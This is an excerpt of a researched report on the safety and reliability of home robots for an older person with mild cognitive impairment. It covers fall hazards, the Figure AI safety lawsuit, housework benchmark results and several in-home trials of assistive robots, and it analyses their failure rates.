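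A two-legged robot needs its motors just to stand still. If it loses power, its joints may go limp, and it collapses within about half a second. If the joints lock instead, it is left standing rigidly on two small feet and can topple. A rigid robot 1.6 metres tall, starting from a lean of 2 degrees, would take about a second and a half to hit the floor. Someone who needs both hands to get out of a chair may not be able to move away in that time.

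To press an emergency stop button on the robot's body, John has to be within arm's reach, where the robot may fall on him. He would also have to remember what the button does. A stop command from Brian's phone doesn't require John to reach the robot, but Brian may not be able to see where John is.

Losing power is also a problem for the hands, because no single response is safe for everything the robot might be doing. If they open, the robot could drop a bowl of soup, but if they lock, it could keep hold of someone's wrist.

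Engineers distinguish between cutting a machine's power at once and bringing it to a controlled halt first. For a walking robot, a controlled halt could mean crouching, kneeling or sitting down before the motors switch off. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Agility Robotics' newest humanoid dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. A crouch that halves the height of the robot's centre of mass also halves the energy of any fall that follows.

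However, crouching takes time, battery power and working joints, and the robot may be short of all three when something has gone wrong. It also depends on software, and if the fault is in the program that controls balance, that program can't be trusted to lower the robot gently. A separate safety computer with its own sensors and reserve power would help, but it couldn't lower the robot gently if a knee motor were broken.

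Reacting to people is harder for a robot in a home than in a warehouse. If it knelt whenever someone came near, it could never hand a resident a cup of tea, and someone could trip over it in a dark hallway. It would have to kneel only for faults and close calls, so safety would depend more on its ability to notice a person under a blanket or behind an open door.

### Lighter, softer, weaker and slower

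Low weight is the most dependable protection against injury when a robot falls, because halving the mass halves the energy of the fall whatever the software does. Making the robot shorter also reduces that energy. But a small, light robot can't do as much of the work people want it for.

Limits on force help protect people from being gripped or pushed too hard. Engineers can build some of this protection into the hardware with weaker motors or with joints that yield when someone pushes back. A limit set only in software is easier to adjust for each task, but it fails if the software fails.

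Walking more slowly reduces the energy of a collision. At 0.3 metres per second, a 30-kilogram robot has about 1.4 joules of kinetic energy, roughly a tenth of what it has at 1 metre per second. Even a collision at the lower speed might upset the balance of someone unsteady on their feet. Speed makes almost no difference to the energy of a fall, which comes from the robot's height and weight, so a robot walking slowly can land about as hard as one walking fast.

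Researchers have worked on most of these measures. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 peer-reviewed studies published between 2021 and 2025 and groups them into four areas: physical safety, cybersecurity and reliable software, standards and regulation, and ethical and social questions. As a scoping review, it maps what the field has studied and where the gaps are, but it does not estimate how often robots hurt people.

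Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, and fewer dealt with the other three areas. Recent work on physical safety has concentrated on avoiding collisions by combining several kinds of sensor, on yielding mechanisms, and on control methods that cope with broken parts and falls. Sárosi also found that key safety standards lag behind the technology, and called for research that treats the areas together. One reason to do so is that an intruder who took over the software of John's robot could also switch off its force limits. A hazard may remain unsolved however many papers cover it, though, and a fall-control method that works in a laboratory may not work on John's rug.

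### Incidents and the lawsuit against Figure

A G1, a walking humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, kicked a small child in the stomach at an otherwise ordinary demonstration in China, with children and adults present (Herda, *Robot kopol malé dieťa do brucha, incident vyvolal veľké obavy* ["Robot kicked a small child in the stomach, incident caused great concern"], June 2026). The incident led to an argument about who was to blame, and it showed that having adults nearby is not enough if the robot moves faster than they can react.

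The most detailed allegations come from Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at Figure AI, a California company that makes walking humanoids and wants to put them in homes. He sued Figure on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, claiming that it fired him for warning executives about the robots, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

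*'Skull-Cracking Force'* describes the complaint in more detail. Gruendel alleges that in impact tests the Figure 02 model produced forces more than 20 times the human pain threshold, and more than enough to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a steel refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash about 6 millimetres deep, and that another came within two feet of kicking someone in the head. According to the complaint, staff worked close to the robots without barriers, training or reliable emergency stops, Figure dropped a certification for its emergency stop, and one physical safety feature was removed because an engineer "did not like the aesthetic".

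Gruendel also accuses Figure of showing investors a detailed safety plan and then cutting it back after they invested. Ngo (2025) notes in *Engineer says he was fired after warning* that the suit came two months after a funding round valued the company at $39 billion, 15 times its value in early 2024.

Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says the company cited a "change in business direction" at the time and had given him a raise and a good review only weeks earlier. In early December 2026, Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) reported that none of the claims had yet gone to trial.

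For now, these are the claims of someone seeking damages in an employment dispute. Several should be easy to check, because impact tests leave records and a hole in a refrigerator would be physical evidence. The "20 times" figure is harder to interpret without knowing which body part it refers to. ISO/TS 15066 allows a steady force of 65 newtons on the face and 220 on the thigh, so 20 times the limit could mean anything from 1,300 to 4,400 newtons.

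The allegations also concern Figure 02, which the company has since replaced with Figure 03, a model with a softer exterior. Even if Gruendel is right, the tests would not show how much force Figure 03 or NEO exerts. The hazard from a fall does not depend on his claims, because a 30-kilogram robot releases 235 joules when it falls over.

### Incidents without hours

A list of incidents is a poor guide to how dangerous humanoids are. The OECD runs a monitor that collects reports of harm from AI. It labels its entry on the Figure case, *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025), an "incident or hazard", but the entry records an allegation, so anyone who counted the monitor's entries as injuries would count too many. Incident lists may also miss a robot that bumps into an employee in private, though they will almost certainly include a kick in front of an audience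 with phones.

The larger problem is that nobody publishes the hours of use. Two injuries would be a good record over a million hours but a terrible one over a thousand. Figure's chief executive said in November 2026 that the company had well over a thousand robots on its campus, but Modern Robotics & A.I. notes that the company has published little data on their deployment.

Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, argues that a polished demonstration shows what a robot can do in ideal conditions, but that safety depends on the rare, confusing situations it leaves out. The article draws on Erikk Cass of iMerit, who lists clutter, pets, changing light and people who move unpredictably among the things that make a home difficult. iMerit supplies data for training AI and so has an interest in robot makers collecting more of it, but the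 point about rare situations holds regardless.

A short record without injuries can be weak evidence that a robot is safe. Suppose 100 households each use a robot for three hours a day for 30 days, a total of 9,000 hours, and nobody gets hurt. Under a common statistical rule, the highest injury rate still compatible with that record, at 95 per cent confidence, is 3 divided by the number of hours, or one injury in 3,000 hours. If Brian goes out for three hours every weekday, John spends 780 hours a year alone with the robot. A month without injuries in 100 homes would therefore not rule out an injury to John about once every four years.

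To bring that down to one injury in a hundred years, the same 100 households would need 234,000 injury-free hours, which would take them a little over two years. Those hours would also have to come from people who, like John, are alone with the robot.

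## What supervised tests have measured

Several research teams have tried assistive robots with older people who have memory problems, usually for a few hours and with a researcher close by. These tests show fairly well whether people like the robots, but they are a poor guide to how often the robots fail, because the researchers seldom counted failures and in one study steered the robot themselves. The best failure counts come from a test without older people, in which a humanoid did housework in rented homes.

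### What people thought of robots they had just met

RAMCIP (Robotic Assistant for MCI Patients at Home) is a prototype robot for people with mild cognitive impairment (MCI). It has a mobile base, a lift, a hand for fetching things and two screens, one of which shows an animated face. In *Assessment of Perceived Attractiveness, Usability, and Societal Impact*, Gerłowska, Skrobas and colleagues (2018) report a trial of the robot at a university neurology department in Lublin, Poland, between December 2016 and March 2017. The 18 participants were aged 60 to 81; ten were healthy and eight had MCI.

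Each participant went through seven scenarios at least twice, in sessions of up to three hours. A researcher stayed in the room, introduced each scenario and answered questions. The right-hand column of the table adds the failure that would probably matter most if John were alone.

| Scenario | Approximate length | Most serious failure with nobody else at home |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a fall | 3–5 minutes | The robot misses a real fall |
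| Helping to turn off an electrical appliance | 10 minutes | The appliance stays on |
| Noticing a problem with an appliance during cooking | 10 minutes | The robot overlooks a hot cooker |
| Dealing with an object on the floor | 7 minutes | The person trips over the object or the robot |
| Reminding about, fetching and monitoring medicine | 15 minutes | The person takes the wrong medicine or a second dose |
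| Bringing a bottle of water | 10 minutes | The robot knocks the person off balance |
| Suggesting contact with relatives and friends | 5 minutes | The call fails when the person needs help |

In the medicine scenario, RAMCIP reminds the person that a dose is due and texts the caregiver if the person refuses. If the person agrees but seems very tired, it offers to fetch the pillbox. It then monitors whether they take the medicine.

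The published results come entirely from questionnaires. On a scale from −3 to +3, the median score for the RAMCIP robot's attractiveness was 1.66 among healthy participants and 1.75 among those with mild cognitive impairment (MCI). Thirteen of 17 people strongly agreed that the robot would make someone in their care more secure. Opinions of its usability were closer to neutral, which Gerłowska and colleagues attributed to the short time people spent with it.

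Ratings from healthy participants and those with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) did not differ significantly on most questions, but with nine people in one group and eight in the other, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The median rating for how easy the robot was to get to know was 2 among healthy participants and 1.125 among those with MCI.

Gerłowska and colleagues do not report how often RAMCIP detected a fall, noticed an appliance or brought the pillbox, or how often the researcher had to help. The 13 people who expected it to make someone more secure were therefore judging the idea of the robot more than how it performed. Even perfect performance would have been modest evidence. If 18 people each did the fall scenario twice, 36 detections in 36 runs would still be compatible with a robot that misses about one fall in twelve.

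Olatunji, Shim and colleagues (2025) also measured opinions in *Robotic support for older adults with cognitive and mobility impairments*. They introduced 12 people aged 60 to 97 to Stretch, a wheeled robot with a telescoping arm. Four had only a cognitive impairment, three had only a mobility impairment, three had both, and two had neither. The researchers excluded anyone with a dementia diagnosis.

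Each participant made one visit of about two and a half hours to a simulated two-bedroom home at the University of Illinois. They watched videos of the Stretch robot, saw it work with a team member, then took a bottle of water from it and made a video call on its tablet. The study was mainly about what people wanted from such a robot. Participants rated deliveries, picking things up off the floor, reminders and safety monitoring highest. Stretch scored 73 out of 100 for usability, and nobody trusted it less after the visit than before.

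The researchers operated Stretch with a game controller throughout, to imitate a robot that obeys spoken commands. This kept people safe and gave everyone the same experience, which suits a study of needs. It also prevented unplanned behaviour, so the trust scores cannot measure how people would react to the robot's own mistakes. One man with a cognitive impairment said that the robot "seems very reliable", but he was largely judging the operator's reliability.

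Some participants raised safety questions themselves. One woman did not understand how Stretch would get the right pills and suggested that it double-check the dispenser. A man wasn't sure whether to pull the water bottle out of the gripper or wait for the robot to let go. Participants also wanted to be able to overrule and stop the robot.

### Which failures needed a researcher

A study in Brisbane recorded what went wrong but not how often. Wu, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *The use of a humanoid robot for older people with dementia*, tested Alpha Mini, a tabletop humanoid, in two aged care facilities. Despite the title, they describe the 11 participants as having mild cognitive impairment. Each participant had individual sessions of 10 to 15 minutes, three times a week for five weeks. If nobody missed a session, the total for all participants was about 28 to 41 hours.

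The robot Adam talked with the participants, performed dances for them to copy and asked them to find toys in a basket, while an iPad displayed its words. The researcher moved out of each participant's direct view but kept watching. Afterwards, Wu and colleagues interviewed the participants, who said they were satisfied with the sessions, although three needed help remembering the details.

Sometimes the program crashed, the screen went blank or the network lagged, and the researcher had to intervene. Adam also failed to pick up speech and misidentified toys, for example mistaking a camel for a deer, but it could usually handle these errors itself and continue the activity. Participants were sometimes confused or anxious when things went wrong, but Wu and colleagues saw no adverse effects.

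These observations are more useful for judging unattended robots than the satisfaction scores from Lublin and Illinois, because they show which faults a robot can handle alone and which need a person. They also cast doubt on Wu and colleagues' conclusion that a robot can lead such activities "without human facilitation". The researchers acknowledge that their help with technical problems may have influenced the results. Without a count, it is impossible to tell how often Adam crashed.

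A crash during a toy game does little harm. If a robot that John relied on to remind him about his medicine crashed, he might get no reminder and not realise that one was due.

### Towels, toys and beds in 30 rented homes

Figure, the company that Gruendel is suing, has published much more exact results for housework. On 17 September 2026, its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and was doing tasks there "without any new training". The robot was the walking Figure 03, according to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* ("Figure rented 30 homes and had robots take a housework test in each"). It ran a new AI model called Helix 2.5.

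Figure's headline result was that the robot completed 56 per cent of its trials, against 9 per cent for a model trained without Index, the company's dataset of human behaviour. 박 (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, took the counts for each task from Figure's chart:

| Task | With Index | Without Index |
|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| Folding four towels | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
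| Tidying away 13 to 15 toys | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| All trials | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

As 박 points out, Figure's text gives 9 per cent for the model without Index, but 35 out of 420 is slightly over 8.

To succeed, the robot had to put every toy in the basket. A towel that the robot folded but left outside its basket counted as a failure. To make the bed, the robot had to bring two pillows and both corners of the duvet to the top and spread the duvet flat. It had one minute for each toy, three for each towel and one for each pillow and each side of the duvet. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended and counted as a failure.

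The comparison is good evidence that the human data helped. The gap of 237 successes to 35 is far too large to be chance, and both models had the same design, the same training for each task and the same test conditions. 凤凰网's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) adds that the evaluation was blind and that none of the three tasks made up more than 1.9 per cent of Index.

Figure had already trained the robot on all three chores, but in other homes and with different toys, towels and bedding. Figure used a separate version of the model for each chore, so the test did not show whether one version could do all three or identify on its own which chore a room needed.

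Other companies are working on the same problem. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), which presents earlier work on cleaning unfamiliar homes, calls generalisation a bigger challenge than agility or dexterity. Generalisation here means doing even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects.

Success rates from different laboratories are hard to compare, partly because the scoring rule makes such a difference. Suppose a robot has 14 toys to put away and the same chance of success with each, whatever happened to the others. To clear all 14 in 40 per cent of trials, it needs a success rate per toy of

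0.40^(1/14) ≈ 0.94

A laboratory that scored each toy separately could thus report 94 per cent for the same performance that Figure reports as 40.

### What 56 per cent means for a morning's chores

If a household asks for three tasks, each with a 56 per cent chance of success, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all three succeed is

0.56 × 0.56 × 0.56 ≈ 0.18

The household would find everything done a little more than once a week. The separate rates for towels, toys and beds give about a 17 per cent chance that everything is done.

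The outcomes are probably not independent, because a cramped, badly lit home may make all three tasks harder. If so, successes would tend to occur together, and the chance of completing all three tasks would be higher than 17 per cent. It could not exceed 40 per cent, because the robot tidied away all the toys in only 40 per cent of trials.

The same arithmetic applies to the steps within a task. In a video, Figure's previous model, Helix 02, unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions over four minutes. If every action had a 99 per cent chance of success and one mistake ruined the job, the robot would finish about 54 per cent of the time. The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the company gave no error rate or number of attempts for the footage, so the flawless run could have come from a robot that fails almost half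 the time.

In *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Salvador (2026) judges 56 per cent too low for handling everyday chores consistently, and Figure cautions that it has not solved general humanoid robotics. Still, changing only the pretraining raised the rate from 9 per cent to 56 per cent, and the higher rate may soon be out of date.

### Why a failed medicine delivery is different

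A badly folded towel is easy to see, and John can refold it in a few minutes or leave it for Brian. A mistake with medicine may go unnoticed, because a wrong tablet can look much like the right one, and John can't undo the mistake once he has swallowed it. A missed dose may leave no sign unless somebody counts the tablets left in the box.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* lists picking out individual pills among the robot's new skills. That takes good fingers and a good camera, but giving medication safely also requires the right drug, dose and time, and knowing whether the person has already taken it. A robot could hand over the correct pillbox without dropping it and be scored as successful, yet still cause a double dose.

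Rates that sound excellent for housework are not good enough here. Someone who takes medicine twice a day needs about 60 deliveries a month. At 56 per cent, about 26 of them would fail. At 99 per cent, the chance of at least one failure in the month would still be

1 − 0.99^60 ≈ 0.45

How a robot fails matters as much as how often it fails. Suppose two robots each complete 95 per cent of deliveries. When the first is unsure, it leaves the pillbox alone and messages Brian, while the second brings the wrong box. John would be much safer with the first, provided Brian reads the message in time.

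A robot can succeed at a task and still hurt someone while doing it. Under the reported scoring rules, a robot that brushed against a person on its way to the toy basket could still pass, as long as nobody had to step in. Helix 2.5 recovers from some failed grasps by backing away, changing its stance or walking round the bed. These movements probably raise its success rate, but they could surprise someone standing behind it.

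The 56 per cent success rate also does not show how many of the 183 failed trials ended because a person stepped in for safety. A towel on the floor and a robot about to fall on someone each count as one failure. For John, the number of safety interventions would be more useful than the success rate.

The Helix 2.5 test was also short, with time limits totaling about 72 hours across all trials. By the previous section's rule for household use, 72 hours without an injury would rule out only rates above about one injury per day of continuous operation.

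Figure's robots have worked longer in a factory. Salvador reports that Figure 02 ran for about 1,250 hours in a ten-month pilot at BMW's plant in South Carolina, moving more than 90,000 metal parts. BMW added safety barriers and partitions for the pilot. The results are reasonable evidence that the robot can repeat a factory job, but weak evidence that it can safely share a hallway with an unsteady person.

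### What changes when the researcher leaves

In Lublin, a researcher introduced every scenario, so participants had just heard what the robot was for when it began to move. John would get no such introduction before the robot brought him a pillbox. The fall scenario lasted no more than five minutes, and everyone expected it. At home, John could fall at any time, perhaps behind a closed bathroom door while the robot was charging in the hall. Even a perfect detection rate in the hospital would not show how often a robot at home would be where it could detect a fall.

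When researchers intervene, they also can't observe what would have happened otherwise. If they catch a robot as it starts to lean, they don't learn whether it would have recovered or fallen onto the sofa. Restarting a crashed program likewise prevents them from seeing whether the person would have waited, tried to fix the robot or become more distressed.

The choice of participants also makes the results look better. The Illinois volunteers were independent enough to travel to the test home, and the Lublin team recruited only people who could give informed consent and communicate with staff. Neither study shows what someone with more severe memory loss would do if the robot behaved strangely.

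People may also become less careful with time. After two months of correct reminders, John may stop checking the pillbox himself and be less likely to notice the first wrong reminder. The Illinois participants spent about an hour near the robot, much of it watching someone else use it. Olatunji and colleagues warn that novelty may have affected their results and call for studies lasting weeks, months or years.

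Researchers could learn more from supervised tests by staying out of sight, as in Brisbane, and agreeing beforehand to intervene only to prevent harm. They would need to record each intervention, what the robot was doing and what the person did next. The number of interventions per hour would give a first estimate of how often John would have to cope alone.

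## Mobile robots that stayed in homes for weeks

Some researchers have installed a robot in an older person's home, explained how it works and left. These trials can show how often a robot gets lost or stuck when nobody is there to help it. All the robots with published records had wheels, and the trial with the most detailed records excluded people with any cognitive impairment. No known trial has put a walking humanoid in the home of someone with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) while the caregiver was out.

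### CompanionAble: two days in a test house

CompanionAble, an EU project that ran from 2008 to 2012, built a robot for people with mild cognitive impairment. *Further Progress towards a Home Robot Companion*, by Gross, Schroeter and colleagues, describes a machine that stood 1.2 metres tall and weighed 42 kilograms. It had wheels, a touchscreen and a cartoon-like face, but no arms.

In April and May 2012, four couples tried the robot in a test house in Eindhoven, in the Netherlands. One partner in each couple had mild cognitive impairment or early dementia. The couples spent two full days in the house but slept at home. The robot reminded them of appointments and medicine, offered memory exercises and made video calls. It had a tray for glasses, keys and wallets, which it recognised by their radio tags. The robot didn't have to search for items in the tray, but their owners had to remember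 to put them there.

The researchers introduced the robot on the first morning and then left the couple alone with it. They came back for an interview at the end of each day and made one video call, around noon on the second day. The caregiver, who was the partner of the person with memory loss, stayed with them throughout. *User feedback and remote supervision for assisted living with mobile robots* (Luperto, Romeo and colleagues, 2022) lists CompanionAble among the trials in private apartments, but these couples were not in their own homes.

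All eight participants liked the robot, including some partners who had found the idea scary. When it made mistakes, the couples excused it with remarks such as "He is not having his day". The early findings do not include a count of those mistakes. Gross and colleagues relied on observation, interviews and diaries, because questionnaires had not suited people with MCI in their earlier trials. The Lublin ratings of RAMCIP deserve some caution for the same reason.

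The researchers did count failures in their own laboratory flat, without the couples. Over four days, the robot drove for 36 hours and made 2,480 trips between three rooms, covering about 17 kilometres. It reached its destination 93.5 per cent of the time. Most of its eight collisions happened because it was using only a laser scanner, which detects obstacles at a single height, or because someone kicked its bumper. Its estimate of its own position was off by less than 20 centimetres on average and by about 40 at most.

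The team also played more than 100 games of hide-and-seek with the robot. It found people at their usual resting places 74 per cent of the time, and people who were standing 87 per cent of the time. If a sensor worn by the user detected a fall, the robot was supposed to find the person, drive to them, ask whether they needed help, and call for it if they said yes or did not answer. The games are weak evidence that it would find someone who had fallen, because that person could be lying on the floor away from their usual resting places.

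The same group later ran a field study, in the first half of 2018, in which 20 older people had a robot in their own apartments, but each person had it for only about a week (Gross, Scheidig and colleagues, 2019, *Living with a Mobile Companion Robot in your Own Apartment*).

### Hobbit: three weeks with one arm

Hobbit was one of the first robots to drive itself around older people's homes without a fixed schedule of tasks. It was 1.25 metres tall, with wheels, a touchscreen and one arm, and its parts cost 16,000 euros. Eighteen people in Austria, Greece and Sweden had it for three weeks each, a total of 372 days. They all lived alone, and their average age was about 80. The researchers did not specifically recruit people with a memory diagnosis.

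Participants could ask Hobbit to pick things up off the floor, carry them, or look for objects they had taught it to recognise. It also offered reminders, games, exercises and video calls, and patrolled the home to check for someone lying on the floor. In an emergency, it could put the person in touch with relatives. No researcher stayed in the home. The developers later recommended a secure internet link so they could diagnose faults without travelling to the robot.

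Hobbit's function for picking up objects, which participants valued most, worked without difficulty on only 18 per cent of the 372 days, or about 67 days. Navigation was much more reliable, with what the developers call a service rate of over 98 per cent. That probably means the share of time for which navigation was available, not the share of trips on which the robot arrived.

The robot had trouble moving around some homes. It was up to 56 centimetres wide and some doorways were only 60, which left 2 centimetres on each side. Door sills as high as 25 millimetres stopped it until the team laid ramps. Some shelves stuck out just above its bumper, and it had no rear-facing sensors. The battery gauge was unreliable, which mattered because the robot needed at least 30 per cent of its charge in reserve to search the home and handle an emergency. Participants had to reach a switch on the robot's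 body to stop it, so the developers proposed a remote cancel button.

Two of the 18 participants had too much missing data for the statistical analysis. Participants generally remained positive about the robot, but their attachment to it weakened over the three weeks, mainly because of the technical problems. They felt no more confident about avoiding falls at the end than at the beginning. *Enabling Long-term Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajones, 2023), a doctoral thesis that draws on the field trials, still treats adapting a robot to individual users in real homes as an unsolved problem.

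### ENRICHME: private homes or retirement housing

A third EU project, ENRICHME, designed its wheeled robot for people with mild cognitive impairment (MCI). The robot reminded them about medicine, led physical and mental exercises, and used radio tags to keep track of things they often misplaced. It used sensors around the building to detect which room the person was in. Ten or eleven people (counts differ) had the robot for about ten weeks.

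Accounts differ on where the participants lived. *ENRICHME*, by Coşar, Fernandez-Carmona and colleagues, presents the robot as an assistant for older people at home. *Memory-jogging robot to keep people sharp in ‘smart’ retirement homes* (Gillman, 2018) places the trial in three retirement homes, in England, Greece and Poland. *The ENRICHME Project*, which covers an earlier session of almost an hour with two older people, describes the English partner, LACE Housing, as a care facility.

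The most likely explanation is that most participants lived in their own rooms or flats within retirement housing, which could make both descriptions true. This matters for John because retirement housing often has staff nearby, and he has no staff nearby when Brian goes out.

Nicola Bellotto, one of the project's lead researchers, told Gillman that some rooms were too small and cluttered for the robot to move through safely. In homes with several people, it also had trouble approaching the right person. Health professionals could operate the robot, but it is unclear how often they did. Participants engaged with it readily, and in one home they named it Alfie.

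The object finder had many faults, often because the robot's fixed route did not take it close enough to the tag. ENRICHME is the trial closest to John in diagnosis, but it offers no confirmed figure for how often a robot would find his keys. The number of people who dropped out is also unconfirmed.

### MoveCare: ten weeks or more without staff in the home

MoveCare, also funded by the EU, is documented in much more detail. Its robot, Giraff-X, was 1.7 metres tall and had wheels, a screen showing blue eyes, and no arms. Between September 2019 and April 2020, researchers installed it in the homes of 14 people around Milan, Italy, and Badajoz, Spain.

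To join the study described in *Integrating Social Assistive Robots, IoT, Virtual Communities and Smart Objects* (Luperto, Monroy and colleagues, 2022), participants had to be at least 65, live alone, be keen to use technology, and score at least 26 out of 30 on a common test of memory and thinking. Their homes had to have fast internet and no pets, rugs or stairs. The woman who believed a neighbour had stolen her wallet scored 23 on a test of this kind, so the researchers would probably have turned her away, and perhaps John too.

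Giraff-X visited each resident two to five times on a typical day. It reminded them to do activities, asked them to weigh themselves and answer short questions, and supervised memory and attention tests on a tablet. Residents could also ask it to find a tagged object, or call for help through microphones in the rooms. Unless the resident called for help, it was supposed to visit only in the daytime and when the resident was at home. For privacy and safety, it never entered bathrooms.

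After installation and training, no staff were present. Technicians could open a web page that showed each robot's position, battery level and current task, and could replay earlier events to find out what had gone wrong. Residents could phone the technicians, switch the whole system off, or press a red button on the robot that cut the power to its motors.

The results cover ten of the 14 residents. These ten had the robot for 10 to 23 weeks each, or 132 weeks in total. Poor internet connections spoiled the trial for two of the other four, even though a fast connection was a condition of entry. One dropped out because the system seemed broken, and the other's robot could hardly move for almost the whole trial. A third resident, aged 92, kept the system off throughout, and the managers of an assisted-living facility switched off the fourth resident's robot during the Covid-19 lockdown.

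### Lost every 31 metres

In the laboratory, navigation, docking and speech recognition had each succeeded well over 90 per cent of the time. In the ten homes, the robots travelled 13.9 kilometres and lost track of their position 455 times, or about once every 31 metres. The rate varied widely between homes. One robot in Milan got lost every 12 metres on average and another every 54 metres.

Luperto, Romeo and colleagues could not establish exactly why the robots lost track of their position, but it often happened where furniture was moved or where one part of the home looked like another. One robot repeatedly got lost around a table and chairs. To limit the errors, the software reset the position estimate whenever the robot returned to its charging station. A lost robot tried to recover by itself, but most of the time it had to ask the resident for help.

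If a monitoring round of John's house were 50 metres long, a robot with MoveCare's average rate would lose its position between one and two times per round. Newer localisation methods, such as the one Bilevich and colleagues tested, would probably do better, but nobody has yet reported comparable data on them from months of use in older people's homes.

The robots also had to find the resident before delivering a message, and they succeeded in 660 of 869 searches (76 per cent). Most successful searches were quick, but in a failed search the robot could go from room to room for a long time. Some of the residents the robots did not find may have been in the bathroom, where the robots could not go.

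The system requested 1,539 reminders, weighings and questions. Of these, 1,130 succeeded, 177 failed and 232 did not go ahead, for instance because the resident was out or had switched the system off. Luperto and colleagues report a success rate of 86 per cent, which leaves out the 232. With them included, the rate is 73 per cent. The system could try again another day, which is good enough for a weekly weighing. But at a 73 per cent success rate, about 16 of 60 medicine reminders a month would not get through when they were due.

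That success rate covers only those three kinds of visit, so it does not measure how well Giraff-X found lost objects. The robot could search for these using either radio tags or its cameras.

Luperto, Romeo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Viability of Socially Assistive Robots for At-Home Cognitive Monitoring*, examined the tasks that needed the resident's cooperation. The system scheduled 251 short questions and received 89 answers. Technical faults stopped 72 attempts, including 29 where something blocked the robot's path and 16 where the connection failed. In most of the other unanswered cases, the resident was busy, was out or had switched the robot off.

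The memory and attention tests took about 15 minutes once the resident had sat down with the tablet. The system tried to arrange them 83 times, and residents did at least part of them 15 times. Eight of the ten residents did so at least once. Luperto and colleagues conclude that a robot can supervise such tests at home without a person present. That seems fair for a test due every few months, because a missed attempt matters little, but the same record would be poor for anything that has to happen on time.

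### When the residents looked after the robots

Early in the trial, a microphone in a Milan apartment falsely detected a call for help. The robot, Giraff-X, set off at midnight to find the resident, who was asleep behind a closed bedroom door. It searched for about half an hour, got stuck in another room behind a half-closed door and asked aloud for help. The resident woke up, cancelled the call and went back to bed. Two hours later, the robot woke him again because its battery was nearly empty, and he took it back to its charging station.

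The researchers had tested how the system responded to a false alarm, a resident it could not reach and activity at night, but only separately. The three had not occurred together in nine days of trials in a private apartment or in tests with care facility residents. If the call had been real, the robot would have failed for half an hour to reach someone behind a door.

The man phoned the technicians in the morning. They replayed the night's events, explained them to him and changed the software, and he stayed in the trial. A few days later, he reported that the robot had stopped in the middle of a room, and learned that he had been standing in its way. He also worried that it moved around while he was out, but it had started a visit when he came home briefly and was still moving when he returned a few minutes later.

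Other residents did similar work. A scheduling fault made one robot keep asking for the memory tests on the days after the resident had finished them. The resident remembered that the tests were only due every few months, postponed the robot's requests and reported the problem. If John's robot repeated a medicine reminder in the same way, he might not remember already taking the tablets.

Several residents complained that the robot "had gone insane" after it asked them what the person next to them on the bus had been wearing. Clinicians use such questions to see whether someone invents a memory, so the residents' surprise was a healthy reaction. The researchers dropped the questions. A person with dementia might have tried to answer them, in which case the researchers would not have received a complaint.

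In each of these cases, the resident noticed something odd, remembered whom to call and understood the explanation. Several also changed their behaviour afterwards, for example by keeping out of the robot's path. MoveCare's good results therefore depend on abilities that dementia takes away. Even in this healthy group, people with lower memory test scores found the system harder to use (usability ratings and memory scores had a correlation of 0.53 among people who completed the trial), although the lower scorers were often older as well.

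Eleven other people had the same sensors and tablet but no robot. Their median usability rating was 72.5 out of 100, compared with 57.5 for people with a robot. A score above 68 is normally considered good. But people with a robot used the scales and other measuring devices more, and those in the main analysis said they felt safe while the robot was moving. One woman who was alone at home during the lockdown asked to keep hers for two more months.

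Most participants also valued the robot's call-for-help function, although nobody had an emergency during the trial. Some residents tried it out of curiosity, then told the robot they were fine. Luperto and colleagues report that almost all participants thought the robot handled emergencies well, but this opinion is not evidence of how it would have responded to a real fall.

### Two projects without confirmed results

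The Open University ran a pilot in Milton Keynes, England, as part of GATEKEEPER, an EU project on technology for healthy ageing. It is unconfirmed which robot the pilot used, whether the robot entered people's homes, or what the researchers found.

The University of New Hampshire's trials are more relevant to John because they use Stretch, the one-armed wheeled robot from the Illinois study, to prompt people through everyday tasks. Graduate students reportedly maintain the robots, which is normal for research, but a family would need someone else to do it. Results from 2026, plans for a randomised trial and details of any alternatives to cameras are unconfirmed.

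| Project | Robot | People | Place and time | Supervision | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompanionAble | Wheeled, no arms | Four couples, one partner with MCI or early dementia | Test house, two days | Partner present, one video call from researchers | All eight positive, mistakes not counted |
| Hobbit | Wheeled, one arm | 18 older people living alone | Own homes, three weeks each | No researcher in the home | Picking up objects worked smoothly on 18% of days |
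| ENRICHME | Wheeled | 10 or 11 people, robot designed for MCI | Probably retirement housing, about ten weeks | Staff probably nearby | Object-finding faults, success rate unconfirmed |
| MoveCare | Wheeled, no arms | Ten people without cognitive impairment, from 14 recruited | Own apartments, 10 to 23 weeks | Technicians online and by phone | Position lost 455 times, no collisions with residents |
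| GATEKEEPER | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Milton Keynes, homes unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| New Hampshire | Wheeled, one arm | Unconfirmed | Homes, duration unconfirmed | Graduate students maintain the robots | Unconfirmed |

Other people were nearby, or probably nearby, in the trials whose participants had diagnoses closest to John's. The trial that came closest to leaving someone alone with a robot selected participants who could deal with its faults.

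### What ten quiet weeks can rule out

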